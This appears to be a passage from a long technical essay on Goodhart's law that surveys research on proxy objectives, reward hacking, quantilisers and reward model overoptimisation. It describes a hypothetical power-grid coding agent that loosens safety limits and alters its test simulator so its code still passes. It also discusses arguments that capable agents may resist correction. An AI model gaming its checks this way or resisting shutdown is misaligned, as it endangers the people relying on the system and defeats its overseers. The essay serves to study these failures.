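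*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second point seems right, since nothing collapses in the example with 100 suppliers. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. More accurate scores would reduce random error, but they wouldn't stop a supplier that has learned to inflate its score.

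### A model of an incomplete objective

We can't tell from the four variants when a proxy will leave the principal worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this question in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for proxies that omit something the principal values.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The principal's true utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world step by step, along any path of feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

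In the paper's example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

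Suppose the lower bounds are zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

| | A | B | C | D | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state by true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best state by the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the agent passes through the middle state on its way to the last one, true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout.

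Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the change with an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the true utility gained per unit of resources used on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In this example it is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. Once all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal, and any further shift lowers true utility while still raising the proxy.

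They show in Theorem 1 that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose that diversity were still above its lower bound in the final state. The agent could then reduce diversity slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, because the proxy doesn't depend on diversity. It could use those resources to increase revenue and so raise the proxy. The agent would therefore not have settled on that state.

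This need not be bad, because the omitted attributes might not matter much. Theorem 2 identifies when the loss can be unlimited. For every number *u*, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ *u* must be *compact*, which means that it contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually either violates the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or makes the world worse than *u*. This condition holds if and only if, for any *u*, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

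The proof that compactness leads to a loss uses the same trade as Theorem 1. The set of feasible states with a true utility of at least *u* is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy value. From that state, the agent can reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy above its maximum in the set, so the new state must lie outside the set and have a true utility below *u*.

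The recommender example illustrates Theorem 1 but not an unlimited loss. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so the example fits the model's assumptions only if the lower bounds are zero or higher. Even if diversity could be negative, a negative value would use up resources instead of saving them, so the agent would leave diversity at 0 and true utility would still end at 14.1.

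### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises *x* alone. It ends with y = 0 and x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. The agent has made the world worse if it started at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but better if it started at (2, 2), where true utility is 4.

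The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to determine whether the proxy does any harm. Theorem 2 shows only that the result would be terrible if beauty could fall far enough, which the actual lower bound may prevent. With a lower bound of −10, for example, true utility would end at about −5.7.

Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound can meet it. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all the states as before, and the agent still ends up in the same corner. But every state now has a true utility of at least 0, so when *u* = 0, every feasible state counts as good enough, and the feasible states stretch to infinity in the direction of less happiness and beauty.

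This second objection partly reflects a difference in aims. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to know when a loss can be arbitrarily large, which is impossible if utility has a minimum. But a principal can regret using a proxy without facing an unlimited loss, so Neth looks for conditions under which the agent simply does worse.

He proposes two conditions. *Minimal Balance* is the condition that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Theorem 1 then implies that the agent does not reach the best state. *Actual Balance* is the condition that some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that the agent makes the world worse than it is today. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state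 without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2).

Neth illustrates this with a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if its papers now have some significance, no number of completely insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommender example, the agent lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1, but Actual Balance doesn't hold. A state with no community well-being could have a true utility of up to 17.3, if the other three attributes were about 5.8 each, and the same is true of a state with no diversity. The condition covers the loss of only one feature at a time, while the agent sacrifices both. Comparing today's state with those in which *all* the omitted features are at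 their lower bounds would cover this case.

Either version of the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since Theorem 1 already shows where the agent will end up and the condition adds that this outcome is worse. The condition is useful in practice because a principal can ask of a particular proxy whether things would be worse than they are now if everything the proxy leaves out were as low as it could go.

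Neth calculates that the agent's final state gives the principal a utility of 4.25, about 2.4 less than the best state. It would therefore be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 units of utility to discover the true utility function and maximise that instead. Compared with the status quo, the principal loses 1.75 if the starting state is (3, 3) and gains 0.25 if it is (2, 2).

### Can we still apply decision theory?

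Neth argues that these results create a dilemma. A utility function broad enough to include everything people care about is too complicated to write down and use. A narrow one, such as profit, is usable but will eventually lead to bad results if an agent keeps maximising it. He concludes that making decisions by maximising some function is often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

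Neth argues that an agent can satisfy every axiom of decision theory and still pursue a terrible goal, so the problem remains even though the theory requires only preferences that satisfy the axioms, not a written utility function. Replacing the proxy as conditions change could help, but the version of this remedy that has a proof requires the principal to measure every feature and its sensitivity, and a principal who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

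He is more optimistic about stopping when things start to get worse. This requires much less information, but the principal must still notice the decline. The harm may appear only later, or the decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. The agent must also let people switch it off.

Neth's conclusion is about the long run, and the theorems don't specify how long that is. A purchasing agent that compares two suppliers by price and reliability has little opportunity to drive everything else to its minimum, while one that redesigns the whole supply chain to reduce costs has much more. The results are therefore a reason to distrust a fixed proxy under heavy optimisation, but not to stop calculating expected utilities. Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard.

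### Proxies that are safe to optimise

A designer might hope to find a simplified objective that could never mislead an agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate whether one exists. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower true utility.

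Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will clean the attic rather than the other two rooms, which lowers true utility from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, this can't happen, because each point of proxy reward the robot gains is worth 1 to the owner, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1.

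This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has a higher average proxy score, 0.5, but a lower average true value, also 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in every environment. If an agent can use any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. If neither condition holds, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and random policies allow small adjustments to these frequencies. Allowing only policies that score well by the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

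The result is less discouraging for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. In the corrected version, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without ranking them all equally, unless the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line. The two rankings can differ only where one of them has a tie, because a proxy that reversed a ranking would be hackable.

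Unhackability is a very strict requirement, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, even if no agent would switch from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore applies the definition to just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that scores highest on the proxy. If the proxy is unhackable on this pair, an optimised policy that scores higher on the proxy than the reference does is no worse on the true objective.

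### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking using a similar comparison. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind. A reward therefore counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that some *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

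This definition excludes two cases that Skalse and colleagues' definition includes. Maximising the exact opposite of the true reward doesn't count as hacking, because nobody would have considered that reward a reasonable proxy. Ending up with a mediocre policy doesn't count either, if that policy still beats the base policy.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, which imitates human driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. Optimising average speed with reinforcement learning breaks this correlation and makes commutes longer than under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

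Maximising a proxy can cause losses even if the proxy was perfectly correlated with the true objective in past data. Suppose half of the purchasing agent's past orders went to a supplier with a 10% discount and were each worth 100 to the owner, and the other half went to a supplier with a 5% discount and were each worth 80. The correlation between discount and value is then 1. A new supplier offers a 60% discount but never delivers. An agent that maximises the discount switches to this supplier, and the average value of an order falls from 90 to 0. This is a case of extremal failure, because the correlation covered only the suppliers that the factory had used. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can limit such losses.

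Theorem 1 offers another explanation of why correlations disappear. Neth points out that its proof doesn't require true utility to rise with the features in the proxy. If the owner cares only about *x* and the agent maximises a correlated feature *y*, the agent will take resources from *x* whenever *x* and *y* compete for them.

### Treating means as ends

A proxy that includes everything that matters can also go wrong, by rewarding steps towards a goal as if they were goals themselves. The chess program in the first section, which took pieces but lost the game, had this kind of proxy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for the steps can be disastrous.

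The example has three states, which we can think of as stages in finding a supplier. While the purchasing agent waits, its reward is 0, and at each step an opportunity arises with a small probability ε. While it negotiates, it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either sign next or continue to negotiate. Signing a contract brings a large reward M, after which the agent has to wait again.

Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them waiting, so an agent that signs at the first chance earns 999/102, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the designer, who knows that contracts require negotiation, gives a reward of 50 for each step of negotiating. Signing still brings 1,000. An agent that signs contracts then earns a proxy reward of 1,050/102, or about 10.3 per step, while one that negotiates forever earns 50 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy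 therefore never signs, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

A reward of 50 is a twentieth of what the contract brings, but the agent can collect it at every step. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this mistake when the states with high true reward are hard to revisit and the agent can remain in some states that are useful only for what they lead to.

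Such proxies can also arise when a system learns a reward from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Standard methods assume that a choice between two short sequences of events depends only on the rewards in those sequences, but people also consider what will happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the data compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the long-run *value* of each state plus a constant. In the example, an agent with this learned reward also negotiates forever. With longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

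The theorem about slight mistakes applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more general but leave the proof to future work, and they doubt that real learned rewards fit their exact definition of a mixture. The example does show that adding a reward to a proxy can make it worse. The agent would have done much better without the reward for negotiating, which would seem helpful to a designer because it gives the agent earlier feedback.

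### What training actually produces

So far, we have assumed that the agent optimises the objective it is given. But a system trained on an objective may not maximise it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the belief that it does the *objective satisfaction assumption*. The paper argues that this assumption is almost certainly false, and that the failure to maximise objectives, together with flaws in the objectives themselves, eventually leads to a loss of control over advanced AI.

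The first part of the argument relies on a standard way of dividing a trained system's shortfall into three errors. Suppose a network checks invoices, and we measure how often it is wrong on new ones. The best conceivable rule is wrong 1% of the time. The best network of the chosen size is wrong 2% of the time, so the *approximation error* is 1 point. Because the training data are only a sample, the network that fits them best is wrong 5% of the time, which adds an *estimation error* of 3 points. Training stops before it finds that network and produces one that is wrong 6% of the time, which adds an *optimisation error* of 1 point.

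The optimisation error can be negative when we measure it on new invoices, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. The network that best fits the training data may have learned accidental patterns in them. Stopping training early might therefore produce a network that is wrong only 4% of the time, making the optimisation error −1 point. The other two errors and the total can't be negative.

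Even with the correction, the assumption is very probably still false, since the errors are very unlikely to cancel exactly. But that tells us little, because a network that misread one invoice in a billion would also violate the assumption. The size of the errors and where they occur matter more. Maier and colleagues argue more convincingly that a system can do well on familiar inputs and fail on unusual ones. For example, an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with leaves may not recognise an insect on another background.

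Maier and colleagues next argue that strong optimisation will turn such gaps into serious harm. They rely on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which proves that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by extreme amounts. If extreme differences are common enough, further optimisation becomes useless (the *weak* form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the *strong* form).

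To see how this happens, suppose that each supplier's score now equals its true value, except that one score in a thousand has a typing error that adds a random amount of up to a million. If the agent chooses the highest-scoring of ten suppliers, probably none of the ten scores has an error, and its choice is worth about 115 on average. If it chooses the highest-scoring of 10,000, the winner's score almost certainly has an error, and the winner is worth only about 100 on average, the same as a supplier picked at random. If bad suppliers inflated their scores on purpose, the winner could be worth even less.

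In the *benign* case, extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, so optimisation remains useful. Maier and colleagues take the term from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the strong form a plausible default, since the proxy leaves so many things unconstrained.

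This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that a bad outcome is the default. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and not knowing how common extreme errors are isn't evidence that they are common. The results also describe the limit of ever stronger optimisation, whereas real training stops at some point. Lower bounds or physical limits may also restrict the damage, as in Neth's example.

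In the final step of their argument, from harmful optimisation to loss of control, Maier and colleagues also assume that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist correction, because these help with almost any goal. They cite work that disputes this. The assumption is also in some tension with the first part of their argument. If training doesn't reliably produce systems that maximise their objective, we can't simply assume it will produce systems that do whatever would raise that objective. Both claims could be true if training falls short in some situations but still produces agents that plan effectively. Showing this would require evidence of how such systems behave.

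Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. Their premises support caution, because some of the possible harm is irreversible. But developers can't know that a given margin is wide enough if nobody can locate the point where a proxy starts to fail.

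## How far to optimise an incomplete objective

A principal who cannot write down a complete objective can put more information into the proxy or have the agent optimise it less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out how much information a proxy would need before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They conclude that designers could rarely provide enough, and would have to limit how hard the agent optimises.

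### How much information a safe proxy needs

In this model, an outcome is an entire course of events, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy that gives every outcome a reward, without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. One is the best *uninformed policy*, which uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot whose movements come from a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the best *uninformed reward function*, where the agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent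 robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce whichever images scored highest, which would probably be catastrophic.

The uninformed policy has expected true reward V₀. The agent with the uninformed reward function has expected true reward V̄, and its true reward has standard deviation σ̄. The paper is about cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is much higher. The designer sets a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and any expected reward below V† counts as catastrophic.

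The information in the proxy is its *mutual information* with the true reward, I, measured in bits. A message of *k* bits can convey at most *k* bits about the true reward, so telling the agent which of two given outcomes is better conveys at most one. Theorem 1 states that the expected true reward can reach V† only if

I ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The KL term is the divergence between two weighted coins that come up heads with these two probabilities. The number p is the *attainability* of the easiest outcome to bring about, meaning the probability, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could produce that outcome if it tried.

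Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The KL term is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

so a safe proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

The bound divides by p because the designer has to prepare for environments that may never occur. Suppose the market could be in any of a million conditions, and different supply plans are possible in each. The owner doesn't know which condition will arise, so the proxy has to pick out good plans in every one. If knowing which plans are good in one condition gives no information about the others, the owner has to supply 2.33 bits for each condition.

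This total is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, but at one bit per comparison people would have to make 2.33 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues describe a much larger case, a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Describing a single outcome there might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives totals that large only if good outcomes are extremely rare, because the KL term grows very slowly as they become rarer. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the term only from 2.3 to about 9 bits.

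In the power grid example, suppose the proxy rewards the coding agent for few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every similar trick in advance.

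### Are outcomes really unrelated?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that the factory's owner dislikes counterfeit bolts gives the agent no information about counterfeit screws. Real preferences are much more regular, and a short rule such as "never buy counterfeit parts" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it in Theorem 2. They group outcomes into *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The same bound holds, except that p is now the probability that a capable agent could reach the easiest cell.

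They argue that this probability may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments. The bound depends heavily on whether this is true. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 delivery schedules that the owner values equally, each possible in one environment in a million. If all the schedules are possible in the same environments, p is still one in a million and the bound is still 2.33 million bits. If they are possible in different environments, the agent can reach the cell in about one environment in a thousand, and the bound falls to about 2,330 bits. A capable agent could almost always reach a cell as broad as "the parts arrive and nobody gets hurt", so the bound would be only a few bits.

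Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. That seems too strong, since nobody has shown that human preferences divide into cells that are this hard to reach. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises a fixed objective while it acts. Marklund and colleagues note that today's developers often stop training early and deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly maximise a reward.

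### One wrong entry out of four

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a proxy that agrees with human values almost everywhere could still lead to disaster. The title refers to a 2009 argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimising the world for a slightly altered version of human values could leave it with little of value.

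They define an *optimiser* as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution over states of the world, and a number *k* for optimising power, and returns a new distribution. It has to meet four conditions:

- When k is 0, the distribution doesn't change.
- As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the target exceeds any given level below its maximum with a probability that approaches 1.
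- As k grows without limit, the expected value of the target approaches its maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent if the target is bounded. Ortega and Braun's choice rule meets all four conditions, with k in place of β and the target in place of utility. A proxy is *catastrophic* if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, lowers expected human value to its minimum as k grows.

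In the simplest version, the world has N possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. If people value no state at exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee whenever β is at least 1/N, which allows one error. One such proxy matches human values everywhere except in the worst state, which it values at 1. If people value *m* states at 1, the proxy generally needs *m* + 1 errors, because it must also undervalue each of those states.

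Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the agent's four values are correct, but the agent crashes the trains if it picks the setting with the highest value. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a guarantee that 99.999% of the values are correct would still allow ten errors.

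In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that requires less than perfect agreement with the human value function. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a spike to the human value function at its worst point. The spike is so narrow that the two functions rarely disagree.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include everything people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. In the previous section's recommender example, suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others. The agent then raises revenue to about 10 and leaves each of the others at about 0.1, so true utility, the sum of all four, is 10.3. This is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two attributes.

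Their theorem for this case concerns *Pareto-efficient* states, in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In bounded worlds, some proxy of this kind pushes true utility to a given level or below if and only if some Pareto-efficient state has true utility that low. Including every attribute therefore rules out states that are worse than another feasible state in every attribute, but it doesn't rule out a state with a lot of some attributes and very little of others.

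### What existence proofs leave open

The wrong entry in the railway table was the worst one possible. Suppose instead that one of the four entries, chosen at random, has a random value between 0 and 1. The trains crash only if the error affects the crash setting (probability 1/4) and raises its value above 0.9 (probability 1/10), so the probability of a crash is 2.5%. The expected human value is then about 0.83, not far below the best possible value of 0.9.

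Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that such proxies are likely, and they describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating the likelihood would require a prior over the value functions that training might produce. They consider a prior that favours simple functions, but its probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine, as do those of AIXI's prior.

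Random errors in an objective are more dangerous when the agent has more states to choose from, as with the typing errors in the previous section's supplier scores. If the objective gives 1% of a million states a random value between 0 and 1, and no state's true value is close to 1, the agent will almost certainly choose one of those states. On average, that state is no better than one picked at random, though it is usually not the worst.

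The danger in such cases therefore depends on how bad a typical reachable state is. Marklund and colleagues assume that almost all outcomes are close to worthless. This assumption is plausible for an agent that can rearrange matter on a large scale, since few arrangements of matter support human life, but much less plausible for one that chooses among established suppliers.

### Sampling from the top 1%

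A *quantiliser* chooses at random from the actions that score well instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea for tasks that don't need unlimited optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

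The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution over actions, such as the orders that experienced buyers would place.
2. Rank the actions by their expected proxy value.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in 10,000 actions drawn from that distribution is disastrous and q is 1%, the probability of disaster is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. For example, if there are 10,000 equally likely orders and one is disastrous, the top 1% contains 100 orders. Even if the disastrous order ranks first, the agent chooses it only one time in 100, whereas a maximiser would always choose it.

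This bound doesn't require anyone to know which actions are disastrous. For any harm that the proxy omits, the quantiliser's expected harm is also at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, provided the harm cannot be negative. Any policy that guarantees this for every such harm must give each action at most 1/q times its base probability. The quantiliser has the highest expected proxy value of all these policies, because it gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows.

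Quantilising can also improve the results. In the typing-error example, choosing the highest of 10,000 supplier scores gave a supplier worth only about 100. The top 1% contains about 10 suppliers with typing errors, worth 100 on average, and 90 with correct scores, worth about 127. A quantiliser that picks at random from these 100 suppliers gets one worth about 124 on average.

Simon's satisficing rule doesn't offer similar protection, because an extreme action can also exceed the threshold. If an agent accepts any plan that earns €1 million, a plan that does so by causing a market crash is acceptable. Whether the agent chooses it depends on the order of its search. An agent that maximises its probability of reaching the threshold may even prefer extreme plans, since seizing more money than it needs reduces the risk of a shortfall.

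A satisficer that draws actions from a safe base distribution until it finds an acceptable one is a kind of quantiliser. Its q is the fraction of base actions that are acceptable. If the threshold is so high that only one action in a million meets it, and the probability of disaster under the base distribution is 0.0001, the bound on the satisficer's probability of disaster is 0.0001/0.000001 = 100. This guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1.

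### The Goldilocks result

The KL penalty from Ortega and Braun's model is a softer way to keep an agent close to a base distribution. A higher k means a weaker penalty. Suppose the railway agent uses the faulty values from the table and starts from a base distribution that gives each of the three safe settings a probability of 33% and the crash 1%.

| k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
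|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |

Moderate optimisation helps because the proxy correctly ranks the three safe settings, which have nearly all the probability. Stronger optimisation makes it more likely that the chosen setting is the one that crashes, which the proxy overrates. The best k also depends on how bad a crash is. If a crash had a value of −10 instead of 0, the best k would be less than 1, and optimisation would bring almost no benefit.

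Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However few bits a designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some strength, does better than the best uninformed policy. The only further condition is that the policies tied for best without information sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. A little optimisation makes good policies slightly more likely on average, while the noise favours no particular policy.

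The theorem doesn't show that a designer's actual proxy is of this helpful kind, or how to find the right strength of optimisation. The benefit may also be very small.

A KL limit also gives weaker protection than a quantiliser. A 1% quantiliser has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. An agent that may choose any policy within 4.6 nats of that distribution can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 disaster to about 57%. This is possible because a KL limit constrains only an average across actions, whereas a quantiliser limits how much the probability of each action can rise.

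### Measuring where the proxy starts to fail

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models from the GPT-3 series. Developers often train such models with a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the decline would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

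The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This resembles a quantiliser with q = 1/n, because no response becomes more than *n* times as likely as before. The other method was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the following formulas fitted the gold score well:

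Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the original model, α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they disappear. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses, and falls back to the original model's level at d = 4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also held up in a later test with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores remained useful under more optimisation. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

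*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

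Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

The limit on optimisation restricts improvement when K is below ln M. Once K exceeds ln M, the amount of data becomes the constraint, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Improvement grows slowly with more data. If the formula were exact and data were the only constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best achievable improvement by only 40%.

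They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that optimisation reached on 128 new prompts. With noiseless labels, a line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted about as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the data don't clearly establish the square root in that case.

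The mathematical model behind the formula assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, as Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues does for outcomes. If that were true, comparing some responses would give no information about the others. Yet the trained proxies improved the choice of responses to prompts outside their training data, so they must have generalised. The independence assumption may still predict how the improvement grows with data, but it is not literally true of ordinary requests to a language model.

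These experiments used a model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues point out that this design misses any difference between the labels and what people really want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### When a few errors are enormous

A KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the proxy's values under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policies arbitrarily close to the base policy have an arbitrarily high expected proxy value. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies may be no better than the base policy.

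For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than *t* is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 in expected proxy value, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹² responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Both policies behave normally almost all the time, so their true utility hardly changes, but their expected proxy value is much higher.

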